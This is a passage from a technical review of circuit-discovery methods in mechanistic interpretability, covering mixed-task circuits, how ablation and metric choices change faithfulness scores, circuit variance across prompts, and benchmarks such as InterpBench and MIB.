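| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture did at least as well as both. Its high scores did not show that it contained two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

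Averaging scores across prompts makes this possible. An edge that scores 0.8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.4, which may still put it near the top of the ranking. The circuits were also large enough to include both mechanisms, since Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of the model's roughly one million edges. A smaller circuit might have included only one.

The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and for seven of the nine tested with plain EAP. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for arithmetic alone. In the other, the two single-task circuits already worked fairly well on each other's task, so there was little to mix. Patching every edge directly was feasible for only one pair of tasks in GPT-2 Small, and it gave the same result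 as EAP-IG. A faithful circuit can therefore hide a mixture of tasks, though not every mixture produces a faithful circuit.

### Does one task have one mechanism?

Researchers are unlikely to mix arithmetic with boxes by accident, but a single task might also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, wording or vocabulary. In one variant of indirect object identification, for example, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names. In three models, they took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

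| Task | Pairs | Both directions work | One works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Failures in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. In one example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse.

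The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Many of these pairs differ only in which of eight boxes the prompt is about. That difference can matter a lot. In one model, the circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on prompts about that box and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. But in the other three tasks, 15 of 35 pairs transferred in both directions. The allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. A second search with fresh prompts might find a somewhat different circuit even for the same variant.

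### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method lists the edges that matter most for each prompt, compresses each list to 20 numbers, and puts prompts with similar numbers in the same group. An ordinary search then finds one circuit per group.

When they mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method was less successful within a task. The groups mostly matched the variants for the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, but the new circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four of those pairs. Random grouping produced some boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

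In the tests within tasks, the researchers set the number of groups themselves because the automatic rule made too many. The method also relies on the same edge scores as the search, so errors in those scores affect the groups too. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. With two tasks in GPT-2 Small, for instance, the method formed seven groups, and only some matched a recognisable variant.

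In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Michael Li and Nishant Subramani also start with a circuit for each prompt, but then keep only the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. If half the prompts use one mechanism and half another, any share above 50% would remove the components that serve only one of them. The remaining common core might be too small to do either task.

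### Naming the algorithm

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a model matter, but researchers still have to work out what those parts compute. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say that people still do most of this work by hand, forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. Researchers who work this way can end up considering very few hypotheses.

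Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take over this work. They used 84 circuits that other researchers had built into small models, so the right answers were known. The agent examines a component, proposes what it does and designs an intervention to test the idea. It tries new ideas until one passes, then moves on to the next component. The best agent assigned 79% of components to the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. Its first ideas were usually reasonable, and its main difficulty was designing and running good tests.

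Stopping at the first hypothesis that passes a test is risky, whether a person or an agent does it, because a different hypothesis might pass too. Suppose a head copies "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. It might be looking for the name that appears only once, or for the name that comes first. Swapping the two names at the start of the sentence would distinguish these explanations, but a researcher who has only thought of the first has no reason to try it.

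There is still a good case for narrow hypotheses, because experiments can show them to be wrong. A search that keeps the top 5% of edges always returns a circuit, even if the task has no single mechanism. Conmy and colleagues also recommend studying a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one is likely to yield a mix of circuits that is harder to interpret.

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 is a good example of a precise claim. One path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. If suppressing one digit makes the model add the other to itself, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supported a separate path for the last digit but counted against this simple explanation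 of how the path works.

### Comparing rival algorithms

Researchers can also test several precise hypotheses against each other. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model might convert both lengths to a common scale. Or it might combine two cruder cues, that 110 is a larger number than 1.2 and that a metre is larger than a centimetre. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a model's preference each explanation predicted on new examples. These are the results for one model on metric lengths:

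| Explanation | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference between the lengths | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A researcher who considered only conversion to a common scale would have found that it predicted 69% of the variation, and might well have accepted it. The rival explanation gave a reason to check lengths that were close together. When the longer length was less than about 1.6 times the shorter, the common scale predicted almost nothing, but the two crude cues still predicted the model's preferences, including many of its mistakes.

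Sasaki and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model's internal signals that correspond to each explanation. They swapped these parts between prompts and checked whether the answers changed as the explanation predicted. The differences in number and unit gave the best results at every layer they reported, although the rival explanations also did better than chance.

Comparisons like this need a way to tell whether two explanations are really different or just worded differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent.

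Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out explanations they didn't test. The winning explanation leaves about a quarter of the variation in close comparisons unexplained, and an algorithm nobody has listed might predict that variation better.

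## Does a circuit's score depend on the researcher's settings?

In DCM, changing a prior can change which network scores best on the same recording. Faithfulness involves no prior or likelihood, but a circuit's score still depends on the researcher's choices. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that a circuit specifies a subgraph but not a model that can run. To calculate a score, researchers must first decide what will replace the signals from the parts of the model outside the circuit. They also choose a metric, a set of prompts and how finely to divide the model.

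These choices can change which circuit scores best, as an invented model with two heads shows. Head A adds 3 to the logit of every name, because a name belongs at this point in the sentence. Head B adds 1 to the logit of the right name, "Mary", but on average across other prompts it adds nothing to "Mary". The whole model therefore gives "Mary" a logit of 4 and "John" a logit of 3. A researcher wants to find the best circuit with only one head.

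| Metric and ablation | Whole model | Keep only A | Keep only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary", zero ablation | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Logit of "Mary", mean ablation | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Logit difference, either ablation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Head A wins in the first row and head B in the other two, although the model is the same throughout.

An ablation changes the system that the researcher is measuring, whereas changing a prior alters an explicit assumption in a probability calculation and leaves the recording as it was. Scores under zero and mean ablation therefore describe two differently damaged models, and more data help less than they do in DCM, where enough data eventually outweigh the prior's width if a connection is real. More prompts only make the score for the chosen ablation more precise, so no number of prompts would bring head B's scores of 1 and 4 together.

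### Early warnings

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring one part of the model at a time. The first adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words, and the second replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

Earlier researchers had used noise to locate the recall of facts in the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, when they used noise, but it was barely noticeable when they swapped words. The peak was two to five times as high with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping gave the sharper peak.

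On indirect object identification, adding noise and swapping words picked out different heads. Noise also made a duplicate token head that helps with the task look harmful. The head largely stopped attending to the first "John" when the second was noisy, so the noise probably broke the mechanism the researchers were trying to find. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words, which gives the model ordinary text.

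They also recommend measuring logit difference rather than probability. If the right answer's probability is already near zero on the spoiled prompt, a harmful component can't lower it much further, so researchers may miss that component.

Miller and colleagues tested whole circuits. They took the published circuit for indirect object identification, which had scored 87%, and changed how they measured it:

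- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Resampling instead of mean ablation lowered it.
- Ignoring the word positions at which each head is supposed to act lowered it.
- Using more prompts to calculate the averages for mean ablation raised it.

The version with edges and specific word positions best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but its median score was well over 100%.

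The score also depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

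Such extreme scores may be fairly harmless. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the scores still varied widely. The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the whole model barely preferred the right answer, so calculating the score meant dividing by a number close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges scored within 0.27 of a perfect 1, while some larger circuits missed by around 80.

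Average faithfulness over a whole task can also be far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence. Readers can't interpret this number without knowing how large the full model's preference was.

### Which task is the circuit for?

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of them computes the proportion of x's so far at each point in a string of letters. One of its edges carries only position information, which is the same for every string.

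Resampling replaces the edge's signal with one that contains the same positions, so removing the edge does no harm. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the model needs the edge. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched for circuits with resampling, so their three search methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead took the circuit needed under resampling as the correct one and had all three methods ablate edges. Each method then recovered that circuit perfectly.

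Both circuits are valid, but for different definitions of the task, only one of which includes working out positions. Similarly, zero ablation of the indirect-object circuit tests the components that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation leaves that step out of the test.

DCM's developers similarly defend priors by saying that a new prior is a new hypothesis. Here too, the defence is weaker when researchers use a default, especially if they then call the result "the circuit" for a task.

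### How much do discovered circuits vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results of circuit searches change with the data and the settings. In GPT-2 Small, they first calculated the exact effect of every edge for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

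They then searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small and two versions of a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated each search on 100 new datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. The circuits' average overlap was 0.56 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap would share about 72.

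Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On a task where the instruction-tuned Llama model must name a later year, two searches used different replacement signals and different ways of combining scores across prompts. One found 28 edges and the other found 10. The overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. Each circuit's answers differed from the whole model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither circuit was preferable by this error rate.

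The difference in size explains part of that low figure, because circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 0.36. On indirect object identification, Méloux and colleagues found an even lower overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge. But those circuits disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, so it isn't very surprising that they have little in common.

Better methods can remove some of this variation. EAP-IG multiplies its average gradient by the total change in an edge's signal, as if the signal changed equally at every step. CEAP, a method from Wu and colleagues, instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change at that step and adds the results. Suppose the signal rises by 1.8 in the first of two steps and by 0.2 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, while CEAP gives the true effect, 1 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.8. In tests on four models, CEAP's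 circuits overlapped across different samples of prompts about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

The effect of prompt wording is less clear. Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges, although every sentence tested whether a verb agreed with its noun. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase prompts for that task, and they compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Averaging over many prompts may hide differences between templates.

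### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Differences between circuits would matter less if faithfulness reliably identified the best one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and ten small models with built-in circuits from the InterpBench benchmark.

They made alternative circuits by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a known circuit with the same number from outside it. The circuits in each comparison were the same size, so none could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

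Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness, F, measured how close its output probabilities were to the whole model's on 100 validation prompts:

F = −(average KL divergence from the whole model's probabilities to the circuit's)

A circuit's held-out agreement, Q, was the share of its answers that matched the whole model's on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, a task about years, Q was instead the share of answers that gave a later year. The researchers varied the ablation when measuring F but always used resampling to measure Q.

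If circuit B has the higher Q but circuit W has the higher F, faithfulness has misranked the pair. These are the misranking rates for pairs of edited circuits:

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

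On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation on indirect object identification, so a researcher can't avoid the problem just by ruling out zero ablation.

Misranking also occurred among circuits found by search methods. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Under resampling, misranking rates on the four language-model tasks ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG.

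Many of those mistakes cost very little. The median loss among them was 0.67 percentage points, which on indirect object identification means two answers out of 300. Such small differences could easily be chance. Counting only misrankings that lost at least 5 points, as a share of all pairs on the four tasks, gives a different picture:

| Source of the circuits | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
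|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by the researchers | 0.7% | 5.9% | 21.0% |
| Found by search methods | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

So costly mistakes were rare under resampling but fairly common under zero ablation.

### How much is disagreement between metrics?

Geng and colleagues interpret misranking as a failure of faithfulness, but F and Q measure different things. F compares whole probability distributions, while Q only checks whether the top answer is the same.

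Suppose a model always gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. One circuit matches these probabilities exactly on 95% of prompts, but gives "Mary" only 0.45 on the rest. Another gives "Mary" 0.55 every time. The second circuit always gives the model's answer, so its Q is 100%, while the first circuit's is 95%. The first circuit's average KL divergence is 0.02, against 0.29 for the second, so it ranks higher by KL divergence. The study would count that as a misranking, although most researchers would probably prefer the first circuit.

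When the researchers used resampling for both F and Q, misranking could only come from such differences between the metrics or from using different prompts. The resampling column therefore gives a rough baseline for disagreement between metrics, plus chance, which is 4.4% on Greater-Than. The rise to 53.4% came from changing the ablation, because the circuits, the metric and the values of Q stayed the same.

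This still doesn't prove that zero ablation gave the wrong ranking. Q depends on resampling too, so it may agree more with faithfulness under resampling. If the researchers had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable one. The models with built-in circuits provide better evidence against zero ablation. In one of them, zero ablation favoured an edited circuit over the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

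Other metrics gave very different results. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with logit difference and probability difference, using the same runs of the same circuits. Under zero ablation, the misranking rates were:

| Task | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 19.5% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| Greater-Than | 53.4% | 24.6% | 29.7% |

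Changing the metric roughly halved the problem on Greater-Than but made it about four times as bad on indirect object identification. One possible reason is that, under the two alternative metrics, a circuit scores higher when it favors the correct answer by a larger margin, even if that margin exceeds the whole model's. A circuit can therefore score higher while matching the model less closely.

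Across all three ablations, KL divergence misranked 26,937 pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. In 57% of these cases, neither of the other metrics made the same mistake. Much of the misranking therefore depends on the choice of metric, though in 22% of cases all three metrics were wrong. Even when all three misrank a pair, the circuit with the higher Q isn't necessarily closer to the model's real mechanism, because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the right answers in some other way.

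### Does the altered context cause the mistakes?

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. When researchers replace signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unusual inputs and may behave differently. One circuit may then score better than another because the replacements disrupt it less, not because it better explains the intact model.

To test this, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits that search methods had produced. In each pair, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness scored at least half a percentage point worse on Q, and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the missing signals to their values in the intact model and recalculated faithfulness. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals for each pair, and a combination counted as a success only if it corrected the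 ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing signals was enough.

This shows that rankings can depend on a few signals outside the circuits. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes, because the researchers had many chances to find a restoration that worked. If a random restoration corrected a ranking on both sets of prompts 5% of the time, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would work. Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful control would be to restore signals for pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked correctly, and count how often that made the ranking wrong.

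In the 50 cases that began with resampling, distortion alone can't explain why F and Q disagreed, because the researchers had measured both in the same altered context. They also didn't recalculate Q after restoring signals, so the "better" circuit was still the one that had done better with the replacements in place.

### Choosing the replacement

Some researchers have looked for a less arbitrary replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but can also insert false information. If a head that was passing on "Mary" now passes on "Alice", later heads may act on the wrong name.

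Their solution is to replace a component's signal with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when the component's signal is fixed at a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Because the constant a is the same for every prompt, it can't carry information about any particular one.

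No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. Resampling from an unrelated prompt amounts to choosing a constant at random each time, so its average loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

Li and Janson tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of a typical component's measured importance under the older methods therefore seems to come from the false information they insert rather than the information they remove.

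To use these constants in a circuit search, Mueller and colleagues start each one at its component's mean, improve it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, and stop early if further steps no longer help on separate prompts. They learn each constant with the rest of the model intact, so it may not be the best choice once many components have been removed.

Optimal ablation resembles estimating a prior's width from the data in DCM. Both replace an arbitrary setting with the one that gives the best score, and both need limits. If the answer to every prompt were "Mary", the best constant could supply that answer, and a circuit that did nothing useful would look faithful. The prompts therefore need varied answers.

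### Reporting more than one setting

No choice of ablation suits every question, so researchers also need to show how much their choice affects the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as it was proposed, with edge ablations if it consists of edges, and stating exactly which task it should perform. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends stating which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors.

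Méloux and colleagues also suggest varying the strength of the intervention. When they corrupted prompts in GPT-2 Small with noise levels from 0.01 to 5, the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own average was 0.56.

Researchers comparing two circuits would find most of the problems described here by making a small table of scores under several ablations and metrics. A circuit that scores higher under only one setting may still be right, but the claim should name the setting. Agreement between metrics is weaker support than agreement between ablations, because researchers can calculate several metrics from the same damaged model. In 2,378 of Geng and colleagues' comparisons of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, all three metrics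 favoured the circuit whose Q was at least 5 points lower.

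## Do circuit-finding methods recover known circuits?

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that there is no established way to prove which circuit in a real language model is correct. They therefore test search methods on small transformers that must use a particular circuit, and count how many of its edges each method finds. To build these transformers, they either write the weights directly or train a network to follow a given algorithm.

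### Compiling a program

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations match those of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position, as an MLP layer can, and others average the values at selected positions, as an attention head can.

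For example, the program that computes the proportion of x's so far marks each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr puts the marking in an MLP layer and the averaging in an attention head, so researchers know which part of the model carries out each step.

Compiled networks look little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every feature has its own dimension, whereas trained models seem to squeeze many features into shared dimensions. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a serious threat to any evaluation that relies only on compiled networks.

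### Training a network to use a circuit

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers with built-in circuits. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained them using a method called strict interchange intervention training.

They start with a compiled model and a new transformer that has the same number of layers but more attention heads. Each head that the program uses gets a randomly chosen counterpart in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP layer that it uses gets the MLP layer there. The remaining components have no assigned role. Training then repeats these steps:

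1. Draw two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Pick one step of the program. Run the program and the network on the base, but replace the value of that step in both with its value on the source. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to the program's.
3. Pick a component with no assigned role and replace its signal with the one from the source. Adjust the network so that it still gives the right answer for the base.
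4. Run the network on the base with nothing replaced, and adjust it towards the right answer.

Suppose the base is "xaca" and the source is "xxxa". Replacing the base's marks for x's with the source's changes the program's final output from 1/4 to 3/4, and the network has to learn to make the same change.

The "strict" version adds step 3, without which components outside the circuit can interfere with the computation. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The assigned component computes 3x, while two unassigned components add x and −x. These cancel, so the network passes steps 2 and 4 perfectly. But if x is 1 in the base and 4 in the source, replacing only the added x with its source value changes the output from 5 to 8. Step 3 penalises this error.

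Networks trained by the strict method are more realistic than compiled ones. On one task, the weights of a network trained this way had a KL divergence of 0.16 from those of an ordinarily trained network, compared with 6.87 for a compiled network.

### Ground truth for one kind of ablation

In the original version of step 3, the researchers replaced the signal of one unassigned component at a time with the signal it produced on another input. A component outside the circuit could therefore still supply a constant that the network needs, or act as a backup for another component.

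This matters when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once. Gupta and colleagues did so with mean ablation in their 16 main models, and accuracy in the 14 that perform classification ranged from 63% to 100%. The model that scored 63% only has to repeat its input. Zero ablation could be disruptive even when applied to one component at a time. In a model that compares the numbers of open and close tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs.

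The researchers later added 69 models. In training these, they replaced a random half of the unassigned components at the same time, which discourages backups. Geng and colleagues tested ten of these models using resampling, a gentler form of ablation, and the built-in circuits matched the whole models' answers 97% to 100% of the time. The improvement could come from the new training procedure, resampling or both.

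The built-in circuit is therefore the true one only in the sense that it contains the parts that make the answer vary between inputs. Search methods that use resampling look for exactly those parts, which gives them an advantage on this benchmark.

### Which methods find the circuits?

Most search methods give each edge a score, and researchers must choose how many edges to keep. Benchmarks often use the AUROC because it doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

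On their 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP, EAP-IG, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that selects edges (Edge-SP) and one that selects nodes. The middle column below gives the chance that ACDC's AUROC on one randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's AUROC on another randomly chosen model.

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
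|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |

On the benchmark, ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The benchmark showed no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, or between EAP-IG and the edge version of subnetwork probing. ACDC's lead over the edge version was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

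EAP's poor result may be due more to the test networks than to EAP itself. EAP relies on gradients at a single point, and Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because the team had trained them until they made no errors. For all but five models, ACDC did at least as well on the compiled version as on the trained one, so testing only compiled networks would probably have overstated its performance.

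### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public leaderboard for these methods. It mostly uses ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown, so it can't measure recovery on them. Instead it measures faithfulness at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its scores, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across those sizes, so lower is better.

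MIB also includes one model trained to implement a known indirect-object circuit. On this model, a version of EAP-IG that varies internal activations had the highest AUROC, 0.81. Versions of EAP scored 0.73 to 0.78, and the standard version of EAP-IG scored 0.71. Random scores should average about 0.5 but got 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths on this one model probably mean little.

Patching every edge directly, the slow procedure that EAP approximates, gave the strangest result. It got 0.28, so edges in the true circuit usually scored lower than edges outside it. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, where MIB can measure only faithfulness, direct patching had the best CMD, 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the 0.28 came from using too few prompts, because the method is slow, or from testing edges one at a time, which misses how they work together. Neither explanation obviously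 accounts for a result worse than guessing.

In a competition on MIB later that year, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains from combining several methods' scores and from discarding edges whose effects changed sign between samples of prompts. But it gives no AUROC for any of the new methods on the model with the known circuit, so the competition showed progress in faithfulness but not whether the methods had become better at finding true circuits.

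### A high AUROC can hide many wrong edges

In 2026, Tan and colleagues reran the InterpBench methods on 16 models with built-in circuits. They also limited each method to the number of edges in the true circuit, then measured precision (the share of chosen edges that are correct) and recall (the share of correct edges that the method chose). CMD is an average over the 16 models, and the other columns are medians.

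| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| EAP | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Even the best methods typically missed about 40% of the circuit. A method can miss this much and still have a high AUROC because true circuits are sparse, containing a median of 5.7% of a network's edges. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 edges belong to the circuit, and a method ranks ten wrong edges first, followed by all 15 correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.96, but only five of its top 15 edges are correct.

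The AUROC figures also depend on how researchers calculate them. The table uses every available threshold, which puts ACDC first. With MIB's ten fixed circuit sizes, EAP-IG comes first and ACDC falls behind two new methods that Tan and colleagues were testing. One of these was trained on 25 models with known circuits to recognize circuit edges. On the 16 test models, it reached a median precision of only 0.53 and a recall of 0.46.

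The last two columns matter most for research on real models, where only faithfulness can be measured. The edge version of subnetwork probing scores much better than EAP on CMD, but EAP finds more of the true circuit. A subgraph can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the edges that normally produce it. Similarly, Geng and colleagues found that an edited circuit can score higher on faithfulness than the built-in one.

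### Agreement with published circuits

Researchers often test a new method by checking whether it finds the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. *S^3martCirc* (2026), for example, describes that circuit as ground truth and treats recovering its nodes as evidence that a new method's circuits are credible.

But the published circuit is only a reference for comparison and may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found it by replacing signals, which ACDC also does and EAP approximates. Because the methods are related, they may overlook the same components, and their agreement would still count as success.

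The published circuit is also incomplete, as Wang and colleagues' own tests showed. Gupta and colleagues tested individual components on 10,000 prompts by replacing their signals, and found that some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer's signal made the model's answer wrong 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, so comparisons with their circuit treat this layer as outside it. A method that correctly includes the layer would therefore score worse.

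The published circuit isn't arbitrary, though. Replacing a component inside it led to a wrong answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it (leaving out the first MLP layer). GPT-2 Small gets about 0.7% of such prompts wrong with nothing replaced, so most components outside the circuit seem to make almost no difference on their own. A method that finds none of the published heads has probably gone wrong, but one that finds 90% of them isn't necessarily better than one that finds 80%.

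### How realistic are built-in circuits?

The networks in Tan and colleagues' test set have between 110 and 1,520 possible edges, while GPT-2 Small has 32,491. Many InterpBench tasks are very simple, such as adding 1 to every number in a list. Each network also performs only one task, so a method never has to separate the circuit for that task from thousands of other circuits that share its components.

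The benchmark's construction also favors neat cases. Tan and colleagues tried to train networks for 30 more programs and kept the eight that passed their checks. The benchmark may therefore lack algorithms that are hard to confine to a few components, although a language model might well use them.

Gupta and colleagues defend simple networks as a minimum test, arguing that a method that fails on them won't work on large language models. That is reasonable if the method fails because it can't find circuits, but less so if it fails because of an oddity of the test networks, such as their tiny gradients. Success on these networks is even harder to extrapolate to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes concerns that results from synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary transformers. Results from the Oxford brain simulations likewise depended on the simulator's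 assumptions.

### Training models with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a language model whose circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

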